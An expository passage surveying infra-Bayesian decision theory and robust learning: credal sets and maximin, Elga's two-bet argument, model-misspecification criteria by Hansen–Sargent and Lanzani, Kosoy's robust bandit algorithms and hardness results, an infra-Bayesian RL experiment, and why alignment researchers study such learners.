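If the agent cannot randomize, its best plan before the toss is to say "tails" whatever happens. This has an expected reward of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin would earn 1 in Copy but only 0.30 in Reverse.

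Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so conditioning on it rules out neither. The worst case for saying "tails" is now 0, in Copy, and the worst case for saying "heads" is 0.1, in Reverse, so the agent says "heads". An agent that updates like this matches the coin, with a worst case of 0.30 instead of 0.5.

The agent gives up on "tails" because of the poor result in Copy. But the plan did well in Copy when the coin landed tails, and conditioning throws that part of its value away. *Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory that Diffractor and Kosoy introduce, keeps it. For each member of the set, the agent records an *offset*, the expected reward from the branches that the observations have ruled out. It also keeps the probability that the member gave to the observations. After heads, the calculation is:

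1. The offset is ½ × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse, because the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails.
2. The value of an answer in each environment is the offset plus ½ times the reward for that answer.
3. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5.
4. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.30.

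These are the same numbers as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the general form. Each member of the set consists of a probability measure μ, a scale s and an offset b, and it assigns a plan with reward function f the value

s · E_μ[f] + b.

After an observation, the agent removes the histories it rules out from μ and adds their contribution to the expected reward to b. It then rescales every member of the set in the same way, which does not change the ranking of actions. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action and the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

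A drawback of this consistency is that the agent may base its choice on an environment that the data have almost ruled out. Suppose one environment has an offset of 0.1 and gave the observations a probability of one in a thousand, while another has an offset of 0.3. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the first environment is worth at most 0.101 whatever the agent does, and the second is worth at least 0.3. The first is therefore always the worst case, and the agent will choose whichever action is best there.

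An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by treating the two environments as separate hypotheses with prior weights. It then averages over the hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. In the example, the nearly refuted environment could change the comparison between two actions by at most a thousandth of its prior weight.

### Is maximin too cautious?

An agent that uses maximin gives up gains it would probably have made. In simulated gambles where one option could be a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret against the best policy was 39.6 when traps were rare, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent. When traps were common and the Bayesian agent expected few, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6 and the Bayesian agent's was about 610. The agent's caution depends on which distributions are in its set. An agent that applied maximin to every possible distribution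 would hardly ever take a risk, while one that applies it to a narrow range behaves much like an ordinary expected-value maximizer.

A single very bad possibility can also make maximin useless. Suppose one plan normally earns 10 and another earns 1, but the credal set includes a disaster in which both earn nothing. Their worst cases are equal, so maximin cannot choose between them. Giving the disaster a prior weight of 1% solves this, because the plans then have expected values of 9.9 and 0.99. The agent could instead minimize its largest regret against the best plan in each environment. The first plan has no regret in either environment, while the second has a largest regret of 9. But adding a new plan can reverse this rule's ranking of two others.

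Another objection is that the edges of a credal set are arbitrary. If no evidence supports a probability of exactly 50%, it is hard to see what supports a range of exactly 30% to 70%. *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), an essay that defends imprecise beliefs, accepts that any exact range is somewhat arbitrary, because the beliefs themselves are vague, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

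This reply works better for maximality than for maximin. A maximin agent with the range 30% to 70% will pay up to exactly 0.3 for a ticket worth 1 if H happens, just as if it were sure that the probability was 30%, so the arbitrary edge of the range sets an exact price. Under maximality, that agent has no settled preference between a bet of 1 on H and a bet of 1 against it, and a small improvement to one bet does not create a preference. If the prize for H rises to 1.05, the first bet is still better than the second under some distributions in the range and worse under others. A maximin agent would now prefer the first bet, because its lowest expected value has risen from 0.3 to 0.315.

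The disadvantage of maximality is that it may permit almost everything. The essay suggests choosing among the permitted options on other grounds, such as moral duties that do not depend on an action's total consequences.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for H is the range from 10% to 80%, and a bookmaker offers two bets, one immediately after the other:

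- Bet A loses 10 if H happens and wins 15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins 15 if H happens and loses 10 if it does not.

The person knows from the start that both offers are coming. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga says it would be irrational to refuse both. But Bet A has a worst-case expected value of −5 and Bet B has one of −7.5, so someone who applies maximin to each bet separately will refuse both.

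Elga also considers and rejects other rules. Using the midpoint of the range, 45%, would prevent the person from refusing both bets. But it would also set an exact price for every bet on H, when the person used a range because the evidence did not support such precision. Another rule would forbid refusing Bet B after refusing Bet A. The person would then have to treat Bet B differently because of a past refusal, even though their beliefs and the money at stake are the same as if Bet B had been the only offer.

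Maximin has a good defense if the person looks ahead. Someone who already holds Bet A has a worst case of −5, and adding Bet B raises it to 5, so they would accept Bet B. Foreseeing this, they compare a guaranteed 5 from accepting Bet A with 0 from refusing it, so they accept both bets. They would still refuse Bet B if they had refused Bet A, just as if it were the only offer, but they never refuse Bet A. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defend maximin against Elga.

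Under maximality, a person who looks ahead may still refuse both bets. Bet B alone has an expected value between −7.5 and 10, so it is better than a certain 5 under some distributions and worse under others. The person may therefore refuse Bet A intending to accept Bet B, and then refuse Bet B as well, because maximality permits that too. To avoid this, they would need a reason to stick to their intention. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga more generally that his assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

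### Distrusting a model by degrees

A credal set has a sharp boundary, so a distribution just inside it counts fully and one just outside it does not count at all. Economists have developed criteria that replace the boundary with a gradual penalty. In the approach that Hansen and Sargent (2001) pioneered, the agent has one trusted model q but imagines that an opponent may replace it with any other distribution p, at a price. The value of an action is

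min over p of { E_p[reward] + λ · KL(p‖q) }.

Distributions far from q have large penalties, so they matter only if the action would do very badly under them. The number λ measures how much the agent trusts the model.

Take a bet that wins or loses 1, when the trusted model puts the chance of winning at 60%:

| λ | Chance of winning under the most damaging p | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 60% | 0.20 |
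| 10 | 55% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 2.47 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | −0.27 |

An agent that can decline the bet should therefore take it only if λ is above about 2.47.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a set of trusted models. The penalty depends on the distance from p to the nearest trusted model. Equivalently, the agent computes the penalized value under each trusted model and takes the lowest. If the chance of winning is 60% under one trusted model and 55% under another, then with λ = 10 the bet is worth 0.15 under the first and 0.05 under the second, so the agent values it at 0.05. With a single trusted model, this is Hansen and Sargent's criterion. With infinite λ, the criterion is maximin over the trusted models, so the agent is unsure which model is right but does not worry that all of them are wrong.

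The KL penalty does not protect against events that have zero probability under the trusted models. It is infinite for any distribution that gives such events positive probability, so the agent never prepares for them.

### Letting the evidence set the level of trust

It is hard to know what λ should be. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, has the agent adjust it according to how well its models have explained the past. The agent updates its weights on the models by Bayes' rule and averages the models' penalized values. It sets

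1/λ = (average excess log loss) / c,

where the excess is how much worse the best trusted model has fitted the data than the best model in a much broader class, and c is a positive constant.

In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two models, which put the probability of heads at 90% and 40%. Each round, the agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. The 40% model is closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.08 compared with 0.31 for the 90% model, so a Bayesian agent comes to favor it and bets on tails. The agent expects to win 0.2 per round but loses 0.2 on average.

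Lanzani's agent also comes to favor the 40% model, but it notices that the model fits imperfectly. The average excess log loss approaches 0.081, so λ approaches c/0.081. Under the 40% model, tails has a 60% chance of winning, so the agent faces the bet in the table above. It takes the bet only if λ exceeds 2.47, which requires c to be greater than 0.2. With any smaller c, it declines the bet and loses nothing. If the coin really did land heads 40% of the time, the excess loss would approach zero, λ would grow without limit, and the agent would bet on tails and win.

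Lanzani compares ways of adjusting trust by whether they make an agent safe and consistent. An agent is *safe* if its long-run average payoff is at least what it could have guaranteed against any outcomes. It is *consistent* if it does as well as the best action whenever one of its models is correct or nearly so. Plain Bayesian agents are not always safe, as the coin example shows, and agents that always apply maximin to their models are not always consistent. Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, an agent using the rule above is both safe and consistent to within any chosen margin. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes, and the right c depends on the decision problem.

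Rules that are always more lenient or always more demanding fail at least one of the tests in some problems. If the models are wrong and a lenient agent's behavior converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A very demanding agent ends up using maximin over every distribution that its models do not rule out completely.

An agent that follows Lanzani's rule may also never settle on one policy. For example, a central bank might follow a cautious policy whose results its models explain well. Its trust in the models grows until it tries a more aggressive policy, but the models explain those results poorly, so it returns to caution. Lanzani also applies the theory to taxpayers. In a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, about 40% of people had beliefs that simplified a complex tax schedule to a straight line, but 20% fewer acted on such beliefs. We would expect this if people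 partly distrust their own simplifications.

Adjusting trust in this way does not remove the forecast trap. The agent's concern rises only when its models fail to explain the results of its own actions. If a wrong model correctly predicts what happens when the agent acts on it, the excess log loss goes to zero and the agent ends up trusting the model completely. A fishery manager whose model fits a depleted stock perfectly would have no reason to let the stock recover and find out how fast it could grow.

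## Can an agent learn to act well from incomplete hypotheses?

To escape the forecast trap, an agent has to try actions that may turn out badly, even though its hypotheses describe only part of what will happen. The simplest setting for studying this is the *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called *arms*, and sees only that arm's result.

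### Robust bandits

In a standard bandit problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaced that distribution with a credal set. Later papers call the result a *robust bandit*. The game works as follows:

1. Before the first round, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. A hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes.
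2. On each round, the learner chooses an arm.
3. The adversary sees the choice and picks any distribution from that arm's credal set. It may take the whole history into account.
4. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

Suppose a bakery decides each morning how much to spend on advertising, from $0 to $10. It makes $1 on each loaf and $3 on each cake. In all of its hypotheses, the expected number of items sold is c + b × spending, for unknown numbers c and b, but the number of those items that are cakes is not specified. Customers' tastes may change from day to day or in response to the advertising.

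An arm's *guaranteed value* is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. For the bakery, the worst case is that nobody buys cake, so spending x dollars guarantees c + bx − x. If c is 20 and b is 2, the best choice is to spend $10, which guarantees $30 a day. If b is 0.5, the best choice is to spend nothing, which guarantees $20.

The *robust regret* over T rounds is

T × (best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward).

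The benchmark is therefore someone who knows c and b but not what customers will buy.

### A weaker benchmark

Most regret bounds for adversarial data use a different benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose c is 20, b is 0.5, and customers happen to buy only cake. A bakery that never advertises earns $60 a day, but spending $10 would have earned 3 × 25 − 10 = $65, so its regret against the best fixed spending is $5 a day. Its robust regret is −$40 a day, because the robust benchmark is only $20.

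Kosoy accepts this weaker benchmark because the stronger one is often unachievable. With infinitely many arms, a learner can compete with the best arm in hindsight only if each day's reward depends on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema depending on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves, and they may switch abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer. Nobody can work out how traffic would have flowed that day under every other timing. But a hypothesis can specify the expected total number of leisure trips without specifying how they divide between the beach road and the cinema road. In the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer waits, so a plan with the best guarantee can give the lights on both roads the same timing.

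Even with the weaker benchmark, the learner must sometimes take advantage of a favorable environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an environment may satisfy several hypotheses at once. A learner with low robust regret under all of them must earn about as much as the highest value that any of them guarantees. If the bakery's class also included the hypothesis that customers buy only cake, the benchmark in the example would rise from $20 to $65.

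### Learning by optimism

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses consistent with the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes narrow the set substantially. Then it discards the hypotheses that no longer fit and picks again. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis.

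If the chosen arm earns as much as the optimistic hypothesis guarantees, the learner does at least as well as the benchmark. If it earns noticeably less, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis, and the learner can drop it. The bakery would first assume that advertising works very well and spend the full $10. If sales were disappointing, it would rule out the large values of b.

Kosoy proves that the algorithm's robust regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, under four conditions:

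- Each credal set restricts only the expected outcome.
- The restrictions are equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too sharply with it.
- A fixed number of unknown parameters identifies the hypothesis, and they enter the equations linearly.

The bakery meets all four conditions. The condition on expected outcomes is less restrictive than it looks, because the outcome can include extra quantities. For example, if the outcome includes the square of the reward, a hypothesis can also fix the reward's variance.

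The bound gets worse when the solutions of the equations barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the parameters can then change the worst-case outcome a lot. Robust regret grows only as log T, however, if the learner's mistakes are easy to detect. This happens when, for every bad arm that looks best under an optimistic hypothesis, the outcomes that hypothesis predicts for the arm differ from the true ones by at least some fixed amount.

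The ban on inequalities excludes many natural hypotheses, such as "each bit has at least a 60% chance of being a one". Kosoy shows why the ban is hard to lift, using a family of examples in which each hypothesis in effect places the expected outcome on one side of a plane. With outcomes in D dimensions, every learner's worst-case robust regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). This bound is T^0.8 in 11 dimensions and T^0.98 in 101, so in high dimensions the regret per round hardly falls as T grows.

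### Markets and longer decisions

In a bandit problem, each choice affects only the current round's outcome, but many decisions affect later ones. Appel and Kosoy handle this by treating a whole episode as one round. The arm is then a complete plan for the episode, and the outcome is the record of everything that happened. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of probabilities can describe how people behave around it.

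Their learner consists of a forecaster, which predicts the outcome of every arm, and a rule that chooses arms by balancing reward against information. The forecaster is a betting market, like the one in Kosoy's work on forecasting, with one bettor for each hypothesis.

Kosoy's forecasting theorem gave no rate of convergence, but this market has one if there are finitely many hypotheses and possible outcomes. Appel and Kosoy measure each round's error by the squared Hellinger distance, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1, from the forecast to the nearest distribution that the true hypothesis permits. With N hypotheses, the total error over all rounds is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with 16 hypotheses, the total error is at most about 8.1 with probability at least 99%.

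Forecasts that satisfy the true hypothesis can still mislead the learner. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The arm always gives 0.8, but the forecasts stay at 0.9. These forecasts are consistent with the hypothesis, yet they are too high every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the forecast reward is too high. This keeps the total overestimate to order √T.

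A hypothesis class is learnable if some learner's robust regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Whether this is possible depends on how much reward the learner could be missing under hypotheses that it cannot yet distinguish from its own forecasts. If this amount shrinks as a power of the forecasting error, and a good enough forecaster exists, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, the class is not learnable. In some cases, the theory leaves a gap between its upper bound on regret, T^(3/4), and its lower bound, √T.

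For decisions in stages, a hypothesis assigns a credal set of next states and rewards to each combination of state and action. With episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that robust regret over T episodes can be as low as

H √(S³ A T),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, provided that the total reward in an episode is suitably bounded. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). By contrast, they cite a result that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

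Even with the new bound, an agent can need a great deal of experience. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees regret per episode below 0.1 only after about 50 million episodes. It also assumes that every episode resets to the same state, so it does not cover an agent that gets only one chance. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a similar bound.

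### An efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits that a learner can handle in polynomial time. Each arm is a point in one ball, and each outcome is a point in another. The reward is linear, and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the expected outcome. As in Kosoy's earlier work, the solutions must extend into the outcome ball, not just touch its edge. The bakery fits this description except for the shape of its outcome set.

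For the bakery, write each arm and outcome together as a list of four numbers: 1, the spending, the loaves sold and the cakes sold. The true hypothesis requires that, on average,

loaves + cakes − b × spending − c × 1 = 0.

All the expected outcomes therefore lie in a flat three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional space. The learner must learn enough about this slice to choose well, but it can ignore directions that the adversary never uses. For example, if customers never buy cake, the bakery does not need to know what would happen if they did.

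Single outcomes are noisy, so the learner cannot read the slice off directly. Instead it keeps an ellipsoid of points that it considers feasible. The simple version works in blocks of n rounds:

1. Start with a small ellipsoid around the origin.
2. For each arm, count an outcome as feasible if the combined point lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no feasible outcomes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst feasible outcome gives the highest reward.
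3. Play this arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid in that direction. Then start the next block.

This learner is optimistic because the ellipsoid leaves out outcomes that the learner has not yet had reason to expect, and leaving out bad outcomes can only make an arm look better than it is.

Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, and the points that stretch it have bounded length, so the number of stretches grows only as log n. With a billion rounds and the bakery's four dimensions, each block lasts a million rounds, and the ellipsoid stretches in at most 175 of the 1,000 blocks.

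A block that stretches the ellipsoid may go badly from start to finish, so it can add regret in proportion to n. In every other block, the average outcome was one that the learner had already allowed for. The reward is then at least as good as the benchmark, except for an error of about 1/√n per round due to noise. The total robust regret is therefore roughly

n log n + T/√n.

Longer blocks reduce the noise but increase the regret from each surprise. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances the two terms, giving regret of order T^(2/3).

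The learner wastes rounds in the surprising blocks, because it keeps playing an arm until the block ends even if the arm looks bad after ten rounds. The refined version ends a block as soon as the surprise is large enough. Let p be the squared distance of the average outcome from the ellipsoid's center, scaled so that p = 1 at the surface. The learner stops after m rounds if m × p has reached 1. The block therefore ends after two rounds if p = 0.5, and after a thousand if p = 0.001.

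The way of choosing an arm changes too. The learner no longer treats outcomes outside the ellipsoid as impossible. It gives each arm the score

min over outcomes of { reward + λp },

and plays the arm with the highest score. Outcomes far from what it has seen still count, but only if they are bad enough to outweigh the penalty λp. The bound on robust regret then follows in a few steps:

1. For any outcome, an arm's reward falls short of its guaranteed value by at most a constant times √p. Unfamiliar outcomes can be worse than the guarantee, but only by a limited amount.
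2. For any p, a term k√p is at most λp + k²/(4λ). It follows that the chosen arm falls short of the benchmark by at most this amount per round.
3. Over a block of m rounds, the shortfall is at most λmp + mk²/(4λ). The stopping rule keeps mp at 4 or less, so the first term never exceeds 4λ, however long the block lasts.
4. There are only about log T blocks. The total is therefore of order λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T gives √T, up to logarithmic factors.

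No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and force regret of order √T. Over a billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, improving the regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T lowers it from a million to about 32,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that the language model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from their notes on the T^(2/3) result.

An arm's score is a minimum over outcomes, and the learner has to find the arm with the highest score. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. The problem then becomes a single maximization with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm solves to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

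### Small changes that make the problem hard

The efficient case has very little room around it. Kosoy and Pathak prove that no polynomial-time learner can keep robust regret low after any of these changes, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This is the natural choice when an outcome is one item from a finite list, since the expected outcome is then a list of probabilities.
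- The arms form a shape with flat faces, such as a cube.
- The coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations may depend on the arm.

In each case, the problem is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, because finding the arm with the best guarantee is itself NP-hard. The proof for the cube uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the cube represents one way of dividing the points, and the hypothesis makes the guaranteed value rise with the number of links between the groups. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners. If the arms form a simplex, there are only n + 1 corners, and a standard bandit algorithm is enough.

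Learning can also be computationally hard even when choosing an arm for a known hypothesis is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, the true hypothesis is that every pair of points in some hidden group of k points is linked. The learner picks k points, and its reward is the share of pairs among them that are linked. A learner that knows the hidden group can pick it. But if the adversary shows the same network on every round, and that network contains a fully linked group of k points, a learner with low robust regret must find such a group, which is NP-hard. The first round reveals the whole network, so more data cannot help.

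These results concern the worst case as the number of dimensions grows. A bakery with two products can easily work out its best plan, whatever the shape of its outcome set.

### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

The theorems do not show how cautious learners behave in practice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first working implementation of such a learner. In its main test, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with 70% probability, and the other with 30% probability. Nothing else happens in a "safe" world, but in a "risky" world the 70% arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this loss occurs on 1% of that arm's pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds.

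Both kinds of agent use ordinary probabilities for which arm gives a reward more often. The Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent applies maximin to the two kinds of world. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

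| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Maximin | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the maximin agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior. Thompson sampling, which chooses arms partly at random, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

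In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret. The maximin agent's median regret was 39.6, so it typically chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm gave rewards more often and then avoided that arm. If the medians are typical, the maximin agent would do better on average than the Bayesian with the 1% prior if more than about 6% of worlds were risky.

This is a test of a wrong prior, not of a missing model, because the Bayesian's hypotheses included the risky world with a weight of 1%. At that weight, the better-paying arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, which is more than the other arm's 0.3. At any weight above 4%, its expected value would fall below 0.3, and the Bayesian would avoid the trap too. The maximin agent's designers had also told it exactly what kind of trap to expect. A test of missing models would need a danger that neither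 agent had among its hypotheses.

In one of the other, simpler experiments, the chance of a reward can change every round, within 30% to 70% for the first arm and 40% to 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and it would not switch even if the first arm consistently gave more rewards. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted ranges would make the same choice.

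Another experiment uses Newcomb's problem, in which the world responds to the agent's policy. An open box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. When the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the best policy is to take only the closed box, and the infra-Bayesian agent does so. The researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

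The trap is also a problem for the optimistic algorithms that achieve √T regret. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, an optimistic learner would start with the safe one, because it guarantees more reward, and would keep pulling the trapped arm until the data ruled that hypothesis out. If a single hypothesis covered both, the learner would avoid the arm but might never find out whether it was safe. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which uncertainties the agent should explore and which it should only guard against.

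### Why alignment researchers want these learners

Much of this work comes from research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kosoy and Pathak argue that alignment is at its core a learning problem. An AI system that acts for its users has only partial information about their goals, the wider world and other agents. Some of those agents may be as complex as the system itself, so its hypothesis class is unlikely to contain the true model. Kosoy has argued since 2018 that alignment needs efficient learners whose guarantees hold even when the true model is missing from the class.

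With incomplete hypotheses, the household robot's guarantee could rest on the physics of its movements, without a full model of the people around it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* adds that maximin gives a lower bound on expected performance, and that this bound may matter more for safety than a prediction of average performance.

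These guarantees are limited in three ways. They require at least one hypothesis in the class to be correct in everything it claims, even if it is incomplete, so a wrong claim about physics would undermine the robot's guarantee just as a wrong complete model would. They limit total regret, but the agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning. They also all assume that the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations, but for an AI system working on people's behalf, a large part of the problem is finding out what those people want.

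The theory is also far from the systems that alignment researchers worry about. The efficient learner handles linear rewards and decisions with no lasting consequences. The learner for decisions in stages has no efficient algorithm. The implemented agent works only with small hypothesis classes and finitely many outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. None of this work trains a neural network. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as "a small step" and suggest looking next for an efficient version of Appel and Kosoy's learner.
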